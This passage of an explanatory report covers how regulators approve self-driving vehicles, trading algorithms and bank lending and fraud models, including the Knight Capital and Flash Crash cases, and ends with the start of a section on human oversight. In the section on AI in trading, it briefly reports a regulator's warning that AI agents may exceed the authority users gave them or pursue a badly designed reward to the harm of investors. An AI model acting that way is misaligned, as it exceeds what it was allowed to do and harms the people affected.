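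Britain approves self-driving vehicles in two stages. According to the UK government, type approval covers technical and environmental standards, and authorisation then determines whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally on British roads. A foreign approval under Regulation No. 185 would therefore take the taxi company only through the first stage. The company could presumably reuse much of its safety case for the second, but it would need new evidence for narrow British streets if the case was based on driving on wide American ones.

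China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that the national regulation builds on the draft global one and adds more specific provisions. China published the resulting standard, which covers cars, buses and lorries at Levels 3 and 4, on 30 July. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 system that has to stop the vehicle must be able to change lanes to reach the roadside, and may stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must switch on the hazard lights, and it cannot drive again until someone restarts the vehicle. An inspector can check each of these requirements on a track in an afternoon. These checks don't show whether the car recognises a pedestrian in the rain, so they cannot replace the broader evidence in a safety case.

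The United States helped to write the global template but is unlikely to adopt it as it stands. Federal vehicle standards must be objective, and manufacturers must be able to determine for themselves whether their cars comply. A judgement that the remaining risk is reasonable does not fit those requirements. Sidley thinks the country "almost certainly" will not copy the text into its regulations, though the text may still influence them. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, for now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

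In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 7390, which would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles. The bill is also intended to replace the current mix of state rules with a federal framework. Consumer Reports wants any federal framework to let states and cities keep their authority over automated vehicles on their roads.

### Should American companies have to hand over their safety cases?

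A country with self-certification could require every company to write a safety case but not to submit it routinely. In the United States, NHTSA would then ask for it when something went wrong. Consumer Reports, commenting on the UN draft, warns that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" and a vehicle's maker alone would decide whether it is safe enough. It suggests that NHTSA either evaluate the cases itself or require independent experts to do so.

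The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replies that federal standards have always dealt with how a vehicle performs and left internal processes to the company. It argues that process rules do not guarantee a minimum level of safety, that they depend heavily on the judgement of whoever applies them, and that outside reviewers would be just as subjective. It also doubts that outside testers are technically able to assess an ADS in complex traffic, and worries about exposing trade secrets.

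Capacity is a serious concern, because a regulator with a handful of specialists could not examine every case in depth, and a hasty review might give the public false confidence. But subjectivity is, on balance, a reason to get a second opinion. A reader who had not written the document could have found the taxi company's mistake about rain without secret data or special equipment.

Routine submission is also useful without a full review. If the company lodges a dated copy before launch, it cannot rewrite its assumptions unnoticed after a crash, and NHTSA can see whether the company had considered the hazard. The agency could keep the copies confidential and examine a sample, starting with those for driverless vehicles that carry passengers. This would cost far less than type approval and would leave self-certification in place, but most companies would still launch without an outside check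 of their reasoning.

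## Testing and limiting a trading algorithm

Trading firms also launch their software without an outside check. European and British rules set out how to test it, and both these and American rules require automatic limits on the damage it can do.

The most detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which has applied since January 2018. The rules apply when a computer decides at least one term of an order, such as its price, size or timing. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that they apply even if a trader has to approve each order before it goes out. Britain kept a version of the regulation after leaving the EU.

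### Before the algorithm trades

A firm must test a new algorithm, or a substantial update, on systems separate from the ones it trades with. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave "in an unintended manner", does not contribute to disorderly trading and still works when markets are under stress. The algorithm must also follow the rules of every trading venue it uses.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes how ten British trading firms tested their algorithms. Some replayed past periods of market turmoil, some invented scenarios, and others did both. The better firms added new data soon after each market shock. Others tested too narrow a range of conditions, and some considered market abuse mainly in surveillance after trading had begun, so they would have discovered from live orders that a model had learned to spoof.

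A conformance test checks that the algorithm's orders interact correctly with the trading venue's system for matching buyers and sellers, and that the algorithm processes the venue's data properly. If it recorded a half-filled order as unfilled, for example, it might buy the same shares twice. Firms repeat the test before a material update to the algorithm and whenever the venue materially changes its systems.

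Someone chosen by senior management then authorises the launch. Before the launch, the firm sets limits on the number of instruments and venues the algorithm may trade, the orders it may place and the positions it may hold. The regulation lets the firm choose the figures. The FCA found that firms generally start with small pilot trades and expand slowly. Many also review an established algorithm from scratch before using it in a new market, much as a robotaxi company needs new evidence for a new city.

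### Limits on a running algorithm

Once the algorithm is trading, pre-trade controls check each order and block it if it breaks a limit. The regulation also requires live monitoring and yearly tests.

| Requirement | What it does | Threshold in the regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks orders outside a set price range | Set by the firm |
| Maximum order value and volume | Blocks unusually large orders | Set by the firm |
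| Maximum number of messages | Prevents a flood of orders, changes and cancellations | Set by the firm |
| Execution throttle | Disables trading after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee re-enables it | Set by the firm |
| Live monitoring | Alerts staff to unexpected trading | Alert within 5 seconds |
| Cancel-all function | Cancels any or all waiting orders, at any or all venues | Immediately |
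| Surveillance for manipulation | Flags suspicious orders and trades | Alert by the start of the next trading day, or the end of it if people do part of the work |
| Stress test | Checks that systems can handle heavy traffic | Twice the highest message count and trading volume of the past six months, every year |

The regulation gives figures for speed and capacity but none for order size. A single figure would not work, since a sensible limit for a government bond would be far too high for a small company's shares. But a firm can have every control on the list and set them all too loosely to stop anything, so ESMA expects firms to justify their limits with quantitative data and count how often each one is triggered.

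ESMA and national authorities reviewed these controls in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had them, but practices differed and were not always robust. The 2026 briefing distinguishes soft blocks, which warn a trader who may then continue, from hard blocks, which firms must have and which no trader may override alone or evade by splitting the order.

The trader in charge and a risk control function that doesn't report to that trader both monitor live trading. Either may need to use the cancel-all function, often called a kill switch. It cancels only orders that are still waiting, so the firm still owns whatever the algorithm has already bought.

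The firm must also assess its own compliance every year. Its risk managers write a validation report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. Some of the firms in the FCA's review had left out whole topics, such as outsourced IT. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator used attestations (formal statements from a firm) to make sure two of the ten firms made progress.

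### The American rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its Market Access Rule, 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule, described in the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system, including those that let customers trade through them. These firms must have controls that prevent duplicate orders, orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders with an erroneous price or size. They must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

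The American rule focuses on the point where firms send orders to the market. It does not tell firms how to test an algorithm or how quickly an alert must appear. The European standard covers the algorithm from development onwards but does not require a chief executive's certificate. In the United States, the *Market Access Rule* page of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, also lists a requirement to register people who design or significantly modify algorithmic trading strategies.

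### Knight Capital

The market maker Knight Capital was already subject to the Market Access Rule when it lost more than $400 million in 45 minutes in August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if it had been run, but Knight did not retest it.

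In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new retail trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight intended to delete the Power Peg code at the same time, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

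On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Orders carrying the reused flag then reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept trading on customer orders that were already complete.

Staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and Power Peg started on those too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to millions of child orders and 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight had accidentally bought a net $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short a net $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In October 2013 the firm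 agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

Knight had no automatic check comparing the shares customers had ordered with the shares the router was sending out. Such a check would have stopped Power Peg almost at once, whatever had set it off. A second technician checking the eighth server, or anyone who had understood the emails, could also have prevented the failure, but only by spotting one particular mistake. ESMA now expects firms to compare the running total of child orders with the original order, specifically to catch loops of this kind.

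The more familiar limits would have done little. The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would probably have let nearly everything through. Knight had a price collar, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including these 212.

An automatic limit on Knight's total position would have stopped the router. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds. The new code worked, so testing it more would not have helped.

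### How much can a fault cost?

Suppose a faulty algorithm buys the same share over and over. It sends 20 orders a second, each for $50,000, which is exactly the firm's maximum order value, so every order passes. The position grows by $1 million a second. The buying pushes up the price, and the firm loses 2% of the position when it sells the shares again:

loss = order value × orders per second × seconds until it stops × 2%

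| What stops the algorithm | Time | Position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic position limit of $5 million | 5 s | $5 million | $100,000 |
| A throttle after 200 executions | 10 s | $10 million | $200,000 |
| An alert after 5 seconds and a person who takes a minute to act | 65 s | $65 million | $1.3 million |
| A person, after 45 minutes of confusion | 2,700 s | $2.7 billion | $54 million |

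The last figure is too low, because selling that many shares would move the price by much more than 2%. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its combined positions.

The result also depends on what the limit counts. If the firm's system counts only completed trades and receives reports of them two seconds late, the position reaches $7 million before the $5 million limit takes effect. The European standard therefore requires firms to count every order as soon as they send it. Knight's position limits did not count outstanding orders. Limits on individual algorithms are also not enough, because if ten algorithms share the faulty component, each can reach its own $5 million limit, and the firm loses $1 million.

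A different fault could go undetected by the position limit. Suppose the algorithm repeatedly buys $50,000 of the same share and sells it again, losing the 0.05% gap between the buying and selling prices. It never holds more than $50,000 of shares, but it loses $25 on each pair of trades. At 10 pairs a second, that is $900,000 an hour. The throttle would stop it after 10 seconds, with a loss of $2,500.

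Firms can also set limits too tightly. A throttle of 200 executions might shut down a market maker's algorithm that is working correctly on the busiest day of the year, when other traders most need someone to trade with.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, automatic safeguards at many firms took effect at almost the same time. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the American futures regulator, reconstructed the day in a joint report that September. A fund company had begun selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 share index. Its algorithm was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

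High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts, then sold them to limit their risk, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000 because traders are reselling the same contracts to one another, a rule to sell 9% of volume doubles the algorithm's sales from 900 a minute to 1,800, even though there are no new buyers.

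A five-second automatic pause on the futures exchange stopped the fall there. By then, many firms' systems had stopped trading individual shares because prices were moving so sharply, and some sellers found only placeholder bids of one cent. The Dow Jones index fell to about 9% below the previous day's close, then recovered much of the loss within half an hour.

Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to spoofing, and American authorities said his orders had contributed to the crash. But the fund's algorithm and the high-frequency traders' risk limits worked as designed. Each could have passed a test on its own, because the harm came from how they reacted to one another. A firm has no copies of its competitors' algorithms to test against, so it can do little to prove that its own won't contribute to disorder. Safeguards at the trading venue are also needed, because the venue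 sees every firm's orders and can pause the market for all of them.

### Why past data mislead

Firms usually begin with a backtest, which runs the algorithm on recorded prices to see how it would have done. The recorded prices do not react to the algorithm's orders. Suppose the backtest shows it buying 10,000 shares at $20.00 and selling them at $20.03, for a profit of $300. If in live trading its buying raises the purchase price by two cents and its selling lowers the sale price by two cents, it loses $100.

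Recorded market data doesn't show how a trading algorithm's own orders would have moved prices, so testing on it makes an ordinary program look better than it is. The problem can be worse for a learning algorithm trained on the same data, because it can build its strategy around large orders that appear to cost nothing extra. Small pilot trades in the live market will reveal some of the error, but not what happens when the firm increases the size of its trades.

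Markets also change. Training data from calm years contains few panics, and a profitable pattern tends to disappear once other firms find it too. The firm can retrain the model on recent data, but this produces a different model. ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider testing again, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change.

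The third problem arises when a firm tries many strategies and keeps the best. Suppose it tests 1,000 strategies on one year of data. Ten are good and return 20% a year on average, while the other 990 are worthless and average zero. Luck moves each result up or down, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The firm keeps any strategy that returns more than 16.5%. A worthless strategy has a 5% chance of doing so.

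| | Worthless | Genuine | Share that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| Pass on the first year of data | about 50 | about 6 | 11% |
| Pass again on a second, unused year | 2 or 3 | about 4 | 62% |

Nearly nine in ten of the strategies that pass the first test are worthless, even though each passed at the usual 95% confidence level. The best of these worthless strategies would typically show a return of about 32%, above the 20% that a genuine strategy earns on average. Testing on the second year removes most of them. As with any test set, this works only if the firm has not already tuned its strategies to that year.

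The firm could raise the pass mark to allow for the number of attempts. To keep the chance of one or more false winners at about 5%, the mark would have to be about 39%, which a genuine strategy would reach only 3% of the time. With a learning algorithm, the firm may not know how many attempts to allow for, since training involves trying and discarding a huge number of strategies.

Regulators have little interest in whether a strategy makes money for the firm, but repeated testing can make safety results misleading as well as profit results. If engineers keep retraining a model until it passes ten stress scenarios, it may have passed more because of the repeated attempts than because it behaves well under stress. An approver should therefore ask how many earlier versions failed.

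### What regulators have said about AI

So far, regulators have mostly applied these existing rules to AI. ESMA's non-binding briefing acknowledges that neither the EU's main markets law nor the technical standard specifically mentions AI. It recommends that supervisors check how firms deal with AI in their yearly self-assessments, and it makes firms responsible for explaining how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It also asks firms to consider AI-generated trading signals when they set pre-trade limits. The EU's AI Act does not currently list trading algorithms as a high-risk use, though the list is open to review each year.

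AI still seems rare in European trading. In a survey reported in ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), 728 firms described 836 uses of AI, of which 10 were in algorithmic trading and 3 in high-frequency trading. ESMA concluded that existing rules "seem fit for purpose", with more detail added where needed. The survey is weak evidence about the large electronic trading firms that matter most here, because a third of respondents had ten or fewer staff and only eight were from the Netherlands, where several of Europe's largest such firms are based.

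The FCA's review created no new requirements but called on firms to keep their testing up to date with technology. In the United States, FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) likewise treats FINRA's rules as technologically neutral. It warns that AI agents may exceed the authority a user gave them, and that a badly designed reward could lead them to harm investors or markets. It suggests firms consider tracking what agents do, restricting their actions and deciding where a person should be involved.

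The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a global body of securities regulators, published an AI toolkit for supervisors in May 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) says the toolkit is non-binding and applies to everything from older machine learning to AI agents. According to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026), IOSCO will next examine how firms govern their AI systems, disclose their use of AI and keep records.

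Existing rules work well for order limits, because a price collar blocks a bad order whether a person, a simple program or a neural network produced it. They work less well for testing, because a model that learned its own strategy may have no detailed specification that testers can use to identify unintended behaviour.

### Should an outsider certify the algorithm?

One argument for outside certification is that firms' own checks can be poor. Before the Market Access Rule took effect, Knight's staff reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied with it. The staff had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error that neither he nor the eight senior employees who had signed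 similar statements noticed.

Such failures also cost other people money. During Knight's 45-minute failure, 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while the firm accounted for over half of the trading in them, and some investors got worse prices as a result. The SEC made Knight hire an independent consultant to review its software development and controls, but only after the loss. Some firms in the FCA's review already had external auditors examine their self-assessments, which often led to improvements. Certification might be especially useful for algorithms that many firms buy from the same supplier, since the FCA found that the buyers relied on the supplier's simulation tests.

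The main argument against certifying trading algorithms is that certification would have missed both of the famous failures. Knight's new code was sound, and certifying it would not have covered the old code on the eighth server. In the Flash Crash, the trouble came from algorithms that each worked as their designers intended. Firms also revise their algorithms often, so a certificate would soon be out of date or would delay urgent corrections. They guard their strategies closely, and an examiner who saw many of them would be an attractive target for thieves. A standard test could even make markets more fragile if firms trained their models to pass it and the models became more alike.

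These objections are much weaker if the outsider certifies only the controls, not the strategy. In a test environment, an examiner could send oversized orders, duplicates and an endless loop of small orders, then check that the controls block them and that the cancel-all function reaches every venue. The examiner could also compare the code on each server with the approved version. None of this would reveal how the firm makes money, and controls should need changing less often than strategies. Such an examination would probably have caught Knight's missing checks a year before they did any harm. It would not prevent another Flash Crash. Preventing one would require trading venues to let competing firms' algorithms trade against one another in a shared simulation, and the firms would have to agree to take part.

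## Validating the models banks use to lend and to block payments

A faulty trading algorithm can lose money within minutes, but a bad lending model may go unnoticed for a year or more, because borrowers take time to default. By then the bank may have made thousands of bad loans or turned away thousands of good customers. Banks therefore rely on model validation, an independent check that a model is sound and performs as intended, which they usually carry out before using the model.

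### The procedure

Suppose a bank builds a model to predict whether someone who applies for a personal loan will default within a year. The validator starts by checking the concept and the data. A model trained on people who applied in branches may not suit people who apply by phone. The validator also looks for inputs that the bank would not have when it decides on the loan, such as the number of reminder letters each borrower received. Banks send reminders to people who have already missed a payment, so a model trained with this input will do very well in tests.

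The validator then compares the model's predictions with what happened to borrowers who were not in the training data. The predicted number of defaults should be close to the actual number. But a model that gives every applicant a 4% chance of default could get the total exactly right and still be useless for deciding who gets a loan. Validators therefore also measure how often a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

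Comparing a new model with a simpler one helps the bank decide whether the improvement is worth the added complexity. For example, the new model might score 80% and an old scorecard with ten inputs 79%. If the new model avoided 20 more defaults a year at $5,000 each, it would save $100,000, which may be less than the cost of explaining and monitoring it. After launch, the bank keeps comparing predictions with results and adjusts or rebuilds the model if the two diverge too far.

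The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. It applies the same principles to models banks buy, even if the seller keeps the code secret. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get the model changed. A model's builder is poorly placed to provide this, because people tend to test for faults they have thought of, and the builder's bonus may depend on the model's launch.

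### When 460 borrowers default instead of 400

The model predicts a 4% default rate on 10,000 loans, so the bank expects 400 defaults, but 460 borrowers default. If borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation is

√(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 19.6

The result is therefore about 3.1 standard deviations (60 ÷ 19.6) above the prediction. Luck alone would produce this many defaults in only about one portfolio in 700, so the validator would normally conclude that the model is wrong.

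But borrowers share an economy. Suppose unemployment and interest rates move the true default rate from year to year, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point around 4%. On 10,000 loans that is 50 defaults, which combines with ordinary luck to give

√(19.6² + 50²) ≈ 54

Now 460 defaults is only 1.1 standard deviations above the expected number, and at least that many would occur about one year in eight even if the model were correct. The shared effect can be tiny for any one person; in this example, the correlation between two borrowers' defaults is less than 0.001.

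A larger portfolio would not resolve this uncertainty. With a million loans and 46,000 defaults, the gap would be 31 standard deviations if defaults were independent, but still only 1.2 with the shared shock. All loans made in one year are exposed to the same economic conditions, so the validator needs more years of data, which a bank with a new model rarely has.

A bank could use the economy to excuse any bad model, so the validator should look at where the extra defaults occurred.

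| | Loans | Predicted defaults | If the economy caused the rise | If the model misjudges broker customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customers | 6,000 | 150 | 172 | 153 |
| Customers from brokers | 4,000 | 250 | 288 | 307 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 460 | 460 |

A recession would probably raise defaults in both groups. In the last column, nearly all the extra defaults are among broker customers. Their defaults are 3.7 standard deviations above the prediction, so the bank should check what the brokers told it about these customers. This isn't proof that the brokers' information was wrong, since a large employer might have closed and put many of the customers out of work. Other lenders' default rates for the same year would help tell the two explanations apart.

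### Explanations, drift and refused applicants

Machine learning makes several parts of this procedure harder. Explanations can become unstable when two inputs carry nearly the same information, such as the number of loans a person has recently applied for and the number of recent credit checks on their file. A model that raises the predicted risk for each application will behave almost exactly like one that raises it by the same amount for each credit check. Retraining on slightly different data can turn the first model into the second, which changes the reason given for a decision.

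One common way to explain a refusal is to replace each input with a typical value and see how much the predicted risk falls. If two inputs, a and b, are closely correlated, one model may rely on a and another on b, yet both refuse the same applicant. This method would then give a different reason for each model's refusal, which matters where the applicant has a right to reasons. Scorecards can have the same problem, but a person choosing ten inputs can drop one of the correlated pair. If a model has hundreds of inputs, the validator can retrain it on, say, 20 random samples of the data and count how often each applicant's main reason changes.

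Drift is a gradual change in the applicants or the economy after training. Because defaults take so long to appear, banks watch the inputs for early signs. Many use the population stability index, which adds up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

over all the bands of an input. If low, medium and high earners made up 20%, 60% and 20% of applicants in the training data and now make up 35%, 50% and 15%, the index is 0.12. Banks often investigate above 0.1 and treat 0.25 as serious, though these thresholds are only conventions. The index also has a blind spot. If interest rates rise and the same kinds of people become more likely to default, it stays at zero while the model gets worse.

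Monitoring cannot show a bank whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 past applicants had been in their jobs for less than a year. Loan officers interviewed them and lent to the 100 who impressed them most, of whom three defaulted. Nobody recorded the interviews, so the model estimates a 3% default rate for all new employees. If the bank then lends to 900 people like those it refused, it will expect 27 defaults, but if their true default rate is 12%, 108 will default.

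The opposite mistake can last indefinitely. If the model wrongly treats a group as risky, the bank stops lending to them and never finds out that the model was wrong, much as the simulated trading agents abandoned aggressive orders after a run of bad luck. To check, the bank could lend to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse. If 12 out of 100 defaulted, at a loss of $5,000 each, the bank would lose about $60,000 and learn that the group's true default rate is probably between 6% and 20%. Credit bureau records of whether refused applicants repaid other lenders are cheaper, but those loans may have had different terms.

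### The same score in two groups

Removing race or sex from the inputs does not prevent bias, because a postcode or shopping history can carry much of the same information. The validator therefore has to compare results between groups. Even a model whose scores are accurate for every group can produce very different results from one group to another.

Suppose a model sorts applicants into a low-risk class, where 5% default, and a high-risk class, where 30% default. Within each class, the default rate is the same for every group of applicants. The bank refuses everyone in the high-risk class.

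| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default if given a loan | 100 | 200 |
| Refused | 200 | 600 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 140 | 420 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 15.6% | 52.5% |

A good borrower in group B is more than three times as likely to be refused. The bank could set a different cut-off for each group, but it would then refuse people in one group while lending to equally risky people in the other, which may be illegal. Statistics alone cannot determine which kind of equality matters more.

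A validator can still look for a model with almost the same accuracy and a smaller gap. One often exists, because many different learned models can fit the same data about equally well. This is also why their explanations are unstable. For most loans other than mortgages, American law generally bars lenders from asking about race, so they have to estimate it from names and addresses before they can measure the gap.

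### Why most blocked payments may be legitimate

Fraud filters have a different problem, which arises because fraud is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a bank's million payments are fraudulent, and that its filter catches 90% of these but also blocks 1% of legitimate payments. The filter then blocks 900 fraudulent payments and 9,990 legitimate ones, so about 92% of the payments it blocks are legitimate.

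The filter classifies 99% of payments correctly, but a filter that blocked nothing would classify 99.9% correctly, because only one payment in a thousand is fraudulent. Overall accuracy is therefore nearly useless here, and a validator should measure what share of the blocked payments were fraudulent and what share of the fraudulent payments got through.

The bank can make the filter less strict. The table assumes that the average fraud costs $500 and that each wrongly blocked payment costs the bank $15 in staff time and lost business.

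| Setting | Frauds stopped | Legitimate payments blocked | Share of blocked payments that are legitimate | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 900 | 9,990 | 92% | $300,000 |
| Medium | 700 | 1,998 | 74% | $320,000 |
| Lenient | 400 | 200 | 33% | $197,000 |

The medium setting is best for the bank, even though three-quarters of the payments it blocks are legitimate. The $15 doesn't include the harm to a customer who cannot pay for petrol late at night. If the bank counted that harm, it might choose the lenient setting. Asking customers to confirm suspicious payments is often better than blocking them, but it does little to protect someone a fraudster has already persuaded to pay.

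Filters for money laundering are even harder to validate. A fraud victim usually complains, but a bank that reports a suspicious transfer seldom learns whether it was criminal. Validators can ask investigators to review a sample of the payments the filter let through. If they review 1,000 out of 989,000 and find no criminal ones, up to 0.3% of the rest, or about 3,000 payments, could still be criminal, by the same arithmetic as for a fleet with no crashes.

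Banks also have a strong incentive to flag too much. Turksen, Benson and Adamyk (2024), in *Legal implications of automated suspicious transaction monitoring*, cite a count of financial institutions fined over money-laundering controls, which rose from 24 in 2020 to 80 in 2021. They interviewed managers at banks and software companies in Ukraine, Estonia and Poland, and found that cost was among the main obstacles to using AI. They suggest that simple rules may be preferable for banks without the staff to maintain a complex model, because such rules are easier to control and explain.

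### The American guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 three American regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The third regulator was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) and a comparison by the consultancy Protiviti (2026) set out the main changes.

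| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to banks with | $1 billion or more in assets | More than $30 billion in assets |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines and pay | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Simple fixed rules | Could count as models | Excluded |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not specifically mentioned | Excluded |
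| Money-laundering models | Separate statement, added in 2021 | General guidance only |

The new guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards", and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance still covers ordinary machine learning, including the loan model above. It would not cover a language model that read applicants' bank statements and recommended a decision. It also would not cover a filter that stops every transfer above a fixed amount, although such a filter can block as many legitimate payments as one built with machine learning.

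In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said regulators would issue a joint request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In May, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) described the request as still planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December. In 2021, the FDIC and four other agencies had asked for views on banks' use of AI.

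### Flexibility or guesswork?

Supporters of the change think banks and examiners had come to treat the 2011 guidance as a rulebook. Orrick reports complaints that it was more prescriptive in practice than intended, especially for small banks. A community bank with one simple scorecard gains little from a full validation every year. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the new guidance also recognises the risk of not using models. For example, a bank that keeps a crude scorecard because a better model is too expensive to validate will go on refusing people who would have repaid.

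Critics mostly object to the lack of guidance for newer AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old framework was a poor fit for language models but complains that nothing replaced it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its AI agents, and the bank has to answer without knowing what they would accept. By June, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already questioning banks about AI, according to a Reuters report cited by Sexton (2026) in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is less worried because examiners already have some tools they can use.

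In November the OCC (2026) filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order, and covers credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. The OCC suggests judging a system by its potential harm and its autonomy rather than its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach is more sensible than April's definition of a model, which excludes simple rules regardless of the harm they can do. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may need to cover rare but harmful events as well as average performance.

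The framework creates no new expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). Banks will surely still read it to find out what examiners might ask. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, received their own questions and risk tiers in September (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

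Some politicians want firmer rules. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general are asking Congress to take the opposite approach to agentic AI from the federal agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

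Lighter checks make sense for models that can do little harm. The $30 billion threshold is harder to defend for lending, because a wrongful refusal harms a borrower just as much at a smaller bank. Playing down the validator's independence also seems a mistake. A rigorous review is possible without separate reporting lines, but it is much less likely when the reviewer's manager wants the model launched. Excluding generative AI probably matters less than the critics fear, since banks can depart from the guidance anyway.

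### Britain, Singapore and the EU

Since 17 May 2024, the Bank of England's model risk principles have applied to banks with its permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The principles define a model broadly enough to include many AI systems and require a named senior manager to be responsible for model risk. One of the five principles covers independent validation. They are supervisory expectations rather than law, but a British bank that ignored them would probably face action from its supervisor.

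In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk. They would apply to all financial institutions it regulates and explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Each firm would list its uses of AI and rate them by impact, complexity and how heavily it relies on them. Firms would have 12 months to comply after the central bank issues the final version.

Of the rules for lending models, the EU's AI Act comes closest to certification. Its high-risk requirements apply to AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness. A bank that builds such a model must check it against these requirements, sign a declaration that it complies and register it in an EU database. Before using the model, the bank must also assess how it could affect people's rights. No outside body has to examine the model first, so the process resembles the self-certification of American cars. The Act sets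 no maximum error rate and no limit on how much results can differ between groups.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. Models already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Banks therefore have a reason to launch models before that date. Regulators will have to decide whether retraining counts as a significant change.

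The Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A bank that has to document its loan model could therefore introduce a fraud filter that wrongly blocks thousands of payments a day without having to meet any of the same requirements.

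## Keeping automated decisions open to human scrutiny

A lending model can pass validation and still refuse people who would have repaid. To catch such mistakes, lawmakers often rely on human oversight, which lets a person follow, question, stop or overturn an automated system's decisions. Oversight covers three different tasks: stepping in while the system is deciding, reviewing a single decision afterwards, and examining how the whole system behaves.

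| | Stepping in | Reviewing one decision | Examining the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car that must react in under a second | Too slow in an emergency | Possible from recorded data, but too late for anyone hurt | Yes |
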